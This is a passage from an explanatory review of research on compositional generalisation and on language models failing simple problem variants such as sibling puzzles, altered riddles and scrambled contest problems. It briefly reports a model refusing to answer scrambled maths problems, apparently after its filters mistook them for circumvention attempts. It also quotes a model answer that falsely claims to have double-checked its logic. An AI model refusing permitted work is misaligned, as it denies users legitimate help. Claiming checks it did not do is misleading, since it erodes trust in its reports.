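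On one of the 200 languages, only 41 per cent of the network's answers were correct. It confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only study example containing "twice" also contained "thrice", but other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so there was enough information to tell the two apart. Woydt and colleagues sampled ten answers per query from a network trained partly on human errors, which lowers its scores. But all five networks tested by Willkomm and colleagues, a team that includes Woydt, scored between 37 and 42 per cent on this language, including one trained without those errors.

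Their retrained version of Lake and Baroni's Transformer scored 95.2 per cent across the 200 languages. But about three-quarters of the queries in its training data used at most one function word, and most were short. Its accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on two-word queries to 64.5 per cent on eight-word queries, although its training data included all these lengths.

Extra study examples could also make the network perform worse. A version trained with 15 examples per language scored 88 per cent when given 25 examples at test, but only 41 per cent when given 40. This is partly because the extra examples made the input longer than any in training. Still, more evidence should help anyone inferring the rules of a language.

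### Both parts right and the whole wrong

Willkomm and colleagues also tested whether the network could combine two rules it had already applied correctly. One function word, *f*, swaps the phrases on either side of it, and another, *g*, leaves them in order. Take the query

RED *f* GREEN *g* BLUE *f* YELLOW

When the language applies *f* before *g*, the first *f* moves RED to the end. The second *f* then moves YELLOW to the front of what remains, and *g* leaves GREEN and BLUE in order, so the answer is YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

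The network got none of the queries of this form right. It answered about 80 per cent of them as if all three function words were *f*, which here would give YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED. The researchers then split each query into two easier ones. For the first, the network had to work out the result of the inner part, and for the second, it was given that result and had to do the last step. It got both right in 98.8 per cent of cases. When the function words were in the order *g*, *f*, *g* and the language applied *g* first, it got both parts right every time but the whole query right only 2.6 per cent of the time.

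This is the strongest evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim, because their stated limit doesn't cover it. The rules and lengths were all within the practised range, the study examples allowed only one answer, and the network could reproduce every example. Lake and Baroni's own network showed the same pattern in the version trained only on correct answers. An LSTM trained in the same way did even worse, usually getting at least one of the two parts wrong.

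### The case for the method

Lake and Baroni's human participants got about one query in five wrong, and nobody has tested people on Goodale and Mascarenhas's new queries or Willkomm and colleagues' chains of *f* and *g*. The results therefore show that the network breaks the language's rules, but not that it is less systematic than people under the same conditions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and it is hard to imagine an adult who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times". They argue that anyone who claims to have matched human systematicity should run these tests.

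*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* gives further evidence that networks trained by meta-learning resemble people. After this training, a network could handle combinations of colours and animals that were absent from its study examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed.

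Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, extended the method to spatial puzzles. Each example shows coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid before and after a change. In one puzzle, objects of a certain shape might rotate, objects of a certain colour might move one cell to the right, and objects with a certain neighbour might grow to the left. Twelve study examples show each change alone and each pair of changes together. The query then shows an object to which all three changes apply. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, and the test uses sets of three changes that never occurred together in training.

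A Transformer with 5.7 million weights solved 78.3 per cent of these puzzles. GPT-4o solved 1.0 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.7 per cent, and o3-mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.5 per cent. The small network averaged 86.7 per cent over four splits of the data into training and test sets, and scored 88.1 per cent on a version of the puzzles with a greater variety of movements, extensions and colours.

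The small network had practised on almost 83,000 items of this kind, whereas the general-purpose models had only the examples in the prompt. Practice also helped a model with 8 billion weights built for similar puzzles, which solved 0.7 per cent at first and 78.2 per cent after fine-tuning on the study examples from the test items. The comparison is good evidence that practice can matter more than size, and that practice also helps outside language. It does not show that the small network is better at combining ideas in general.

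The network also depended heavily on seeing changes combined in pairs. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the study examples with single changes, average accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 75.3 per cent. Removing the pairs instead lowered it to 21.0 per cent, with large differences between the four divisions of the data. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that going directly from single changes to three at once is simply harder. Willkomm and colleagues see this as the same reliance on practised combinations that they found in the miniature languages.

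### Behaviour and explanation

All these scores are evidence about behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a network whose scores exactly matched people's would not provide the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Lake and Baroni do not explain why their training should guarantee systematic behaviour, or how such behaviour arises when it does.

Woydt and colleagues set a different standard, under which a single systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. By that standard, the behavioural failures also matter for explaining human systematicity. If people have no gaps like the one between "RED surround RED" and "BLUE surround RED", a method that leaves such gaps cannot explain why people lack them.

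Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become more systematic through practice, since they get better at learning and combining words as they grow up. This could be part of an explanation, but their experiment does not test it. They acknowledge that children do not learn from thousands of artificial grammars, and say they aimed to model adults' skills, not how adults acquire them.

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) gives a more direct explanation by tracing how a small Transformer solves one task of this kind. The researchers described what its attention heads do as a series of readable steps, then used this description to change the network's behaviour by editing its internal activity. According to Willkomm and colleagues, such studies have so far covered only individual tasks, such as applying one function word, and not a whole language.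 These studies therefore do not yet explain why a network can answer both parts of a query correctly but still get the whole query wrong.

Training on a wider range of languages might fix that failure, but Willkomm and colleagues expect that practising the failed combination would only add one more familiar pattern, without teaching the network to derive new ones. To test this, they propose widening the training and checking whether the failure disappears or moves to combinations the network still has not practised.

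## Do today's large language models still fail on simple variants?

Large language models released in 2026 still fail on some simple variants. The failure rate differs greatly between models and depends partly on whether a model can reason before it answers. To test a model, researchers take a problem that it can often solve, change a detail that should not matter, and check whether the answer is still right. They use this method because they can't keep a common word or sentence structure out of the training data of such a model.

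### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Suppose Alice has four sisters and one brother. Her brother has five sisters: those four and Alice. If Alice has *M* sisters, each of her brothers has *M* + 1, however many brothers there are. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues gave this puzzle to the leading models of the time. They used four versions, which differed in the numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters came first. They ran each version at least 30 times with each of three sets of instructions.

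Averaged across versions of the problem, GPT-4o was right 65 per cent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43 per cent, while most other models scored below 20 per cent. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was nearly always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but nearly always right when she had four brothers and one sister.

The usual mistake was to leave Alice out when counting her brother's sisters. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints an answer in which a model correctly states that Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, then concludes that he has as many sisters as she does and claims to have double-checked the logic. On the versions where models did poorly, this wrong number was their most common answer, so taking the majority answer over several attempts would not have helped.

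Nezhurina and colleagues also asked models how many siblings Alice has, how many girls there are, and how many brothers Alice's sister has. Even models that never solved the original puzzle got nearly all of these right, so the arithmetic and the family words did not cause the failure. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the failure to the switch from Alice's point of view to her brother's, and compares the failure to the reversal curse.

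The control questions are compatible with that explanation but do not establish it. To count the girls, a model must include Alice but need not change the point of view. It can answer the question about her sister's brothers by repeating a number from the puzzle. No control question requires both steps, and the models may have failed to combine two steps they could do separately, as the network trained on miniature languages did with its chains of function words.

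Ambiguous wording explains little of the difference in scores between the four versions. Any doubt about whether Alice and her brother share both parents would apply equally to all four. Adding "Alice is female", which the word "she" already implied, raised average scores but left large differences between versions.

Some later models did much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released after the puzzle became public, was right every time on three of the four versions. But its accuracy fell sharply on a close variant that asks how many brothers Alice has if her brother Bob has six brothers. The answer is seven, because Bob counts too. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that similar puzzles had entered the model's training data. They produced the same pattern in a small Llama model by fine-tuning it on the original puzzle, which shows that their explanation is possible but not that it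 is true of Claude.

OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, scored close to 100 per cent on both puzzles. It did equally well on a harder puzzle about cousins, on which o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored close to zero. But on a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from below 60 to above 80 per cent across versions that differed in a single number.

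### School problems with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models, giving each model eight worked examples and asking it to write out its steps.

They also added conditions to some questions, such as a discount on the price of a phone call. In other variants, they added a remark that didn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

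The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82 | 45 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Only the new names and numbers clearly produce simple variants in the sense used here, and they had little effect on the strongest models. Across models, changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because some of the original questions had been in the training data.

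Even this modest drop is uncertain. A score of 90 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of three percentage points, so chance could produce a difference of several points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops in most models with a test that treats the original score as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under a test proposed by Desi Ivanova and colleagues, which allows for uncertainty in both scores.

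The irrelevant remarks lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 32 points, which chance cannot explain. Ambiguous wording may explain part of the drop. One question is how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about what remains. Other questions are unambiguous. In one, the model is given today's prices for some school supplies, told that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

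School maths problems usually include only numbers that the solution needs. A model that has learned to use every number will solve most of them, but fail when one of the numbers is irrelevant. Showing models the correct method did not reliably help. When Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant remark, Llama 3 8B did no better than before, although a few weaker models improved considerably.

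### Riddles without a trick

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues altered 30 riddles this way in *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), keeping each riddle's form but removing its trick.

They asked each of nine models all 60 questions ten times, requesting one answer with a one-sentence explanation. None of the models could reason before answering. One hundred adults each answered three original riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. The table gives accuracy as the percentage of answers that the researchers accepted as logically valid.

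| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

In about 91 per cent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models responded as if the question contained a trick. These questions require almost no reasoning, so the models probably struggled to recognise that a straightforward answer was enough.

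Models seem to fail on the altered riddles partly because they have memorised the originals. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. When a model's memory score for a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43 per cent higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24 per cent lower.

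This is fairly direct evidence that familiar text can lead a model to answer the familiar question instead of the one it was given. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered most of the altered ones correctly, so the error is not inevitable.

The wording of some questions is also partly responsible. "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining, even when nothing does. One original riddle mentions a railroad crossing and asks "Can you spell that without any R's?" The answer is T-H-A-T. The altered version asks for a spelling without any T's, and the expected answer is no, because "that" contains a T. This answer still depends on the original wordplay, so someone who took "that" to mean "Railroad Crossing" could truthfully answer yes and would be marked wrong.

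The comparison also favoured people in some ways. They saw altered and original riddles in the same session, which could have alerted them that some had no trick, whereas the models received each question separately. People could also think for as long as they liked. Fascendini and colleagues' results therefore show how the models respond without reasoning, but not how they would do with it.

### Counting cities and counting chemicals

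The procedure for counting a list is the same whether it contains cities or chemicals. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (January 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka tested whether language models' counting is also unaffected by the kind of item. They made lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and symbols such as emojis. For each kind, they made 20 lists in each of four length ranges, which together ran from about seven items to 650. Vertical bars separated the items, none were repeated, and all of them were to be counted.

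In the study, the gap between a model's accuracy on its best and worst kinds of item was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Only o3 ran with a reasoning setting, at medium effort. The study has no human baseline, and people would surely make mistakes too when counting hundreds of items.

The two smaller gaps could be mostly chance, because each accuracy is based on 80 lists. If a model were equally good at all six kinds and right half the time, the best and worst of its six scores would still differ by about 14 points on average. The gaps for o3 and Claude are too large to be mostly chance.

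Ríos-García and colleagues then looked for simpler causes. Naming the separator in the question or putting a tag around each item made almost no difference to o3 or Claude. Most of the models were better at adding such tags than at counting, so they could evidently tell where one item ended and the next began.

Length is harder to rule out. A chemical name averages about 41 tokens and a city about three, so lists with the same number of items differ greatly in total length. The researchers therefore also compared lists with equal numbers of tokens, and every model still had a gap of more than 25 points. But a list of 1,000 tokens holds roughly 24 chemicals or more than 200 cities, so these lists differ greatly in number of items instead. Models also had surprising trouble with symbols, which are short, and did fairly well on phone numbers, which is better evidence that length isn't the whole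 explanation.

More than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten, compared with the roughly one in ten expected by chance. This suggests that the models were often estimating instead of counting. An estimate can easily depend on what the items are, much as the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B responded to particular ranges of numbers.

In a further test, the problem remained when three of the models could run Python code before submitting a list and its length. Their accuracy rose, but the gap in accuracy between kinds of item widened, even though a very short program can count any of these lists.

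### Competition problems in scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues took problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for secondary-school students, and altered the text in 13 reversible ways without changing the problems themselves. Some changes added double negatives or replaced words with opposites defined in the prompt. Others reversed the word order, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid.

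When the text needed decoding, the prompt explained how to do it. All eight models could reason before answering, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at their highest reasoning settings. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but this is their judgement, not a measured human score.

Averaged over all 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but mainly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions, so the drop is poor evidence of its mathematical ability. Of the other five models, whose weights anyone can download, Nemotron-7B lost 53 points and Qwen3-30B lost 47.

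All the models handled the double negatives, defined opposites and similar substitutions relatively well, and these changes come closest to simple variants. The large losses came when changes broke words into separate characters or moved them around a grid. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99 per cent when the text ran back and forth along the rows, but 65 per cent when it ran down one column and up the next. On the same two layouts, Qwen3-30B scored 16 per cent and about 1 per cent.

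Decoding such a grid is a substantial task in itself, especially for a model that reads tokens instead of letters. People would probably also make copying errors. The models' answers could not exceed 32,000 tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached this limit as wrong, so some answers may have been marked wrong because the model ran out of space.

### What reasoning before answering changes

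Asking models to think carefully barely improved performance on the Alice puzzle in 2024. GPT-4's accuracy still ranged from almost zero to almost 100 per cent depending on the numbers in the puzzle. Models trained to reason at length did better, but one of them, o1-mini, still failed on the puzzle about cousins. Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models may differ in other ways.

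Comparisons within a single model are more informative. Reasoning nearly closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions and removed most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trouble with implausible nested sentences. But when Ríos-García and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort, its counting accuracy hardly changed, and the gap between kinds of item tended to grow.

A model can work through a nested sentence one clause at a time and write down each result, but to count 600 items reliably, it must write down or otherwise track every item. Spending extra effort on a better estimate helps little. Reasoning can also start from a misreading of the question. In its answer about Liam's school supplies, o1-preview calculated every step correctly but used last year's prices.

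Long reasoning may itself cause errors. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt, all in ordinary text, and scored only the last. All five downloadable models did worse on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew, while the proprietary models were less affected. In the models whose attention the researchers could measure, 10 to 16.5 per cent of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the earlier problems during work on the last one. This may have caused the errors, but the researchers did not test whether blocking that attention would prevent them.

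None of these studies covers the models released in autumn 2026. With reasoning, those models may do far better on the altered riddles in particular, because a brief check would show that a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday.

### Careless steps and difficult proofs

Some of the models' failures look like the careless mistakes people make in problems they know how to solve. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on proofs in a simple logical notation, in which a program can check every step. The models often made invalid inferences that they rejected when they saw the same inference by itself. They made these errors even when their overall plan for the proof was good.

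Random carelessness explains the other results less well. GPT-4 failed consistently with one pair of numbers and succeeded with another, and most wrong counts were round numbers. Carelessness would not produce these patterns, so a leftover shortcut is more likely. People have systematic biases too, though not always the same ones. In Fascendini and colleagues' experiment, people tended to take real riddles too literally, while the models answered as if there were tricks where there were none.

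Highly capable models also fail in this way. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, scored about 22 per cent on competition problems from FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, while the average team of human mathematicians scored about 19 per cent. But the same model succeeded only 6 per cent of the time on one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's own proof-writing tasks.
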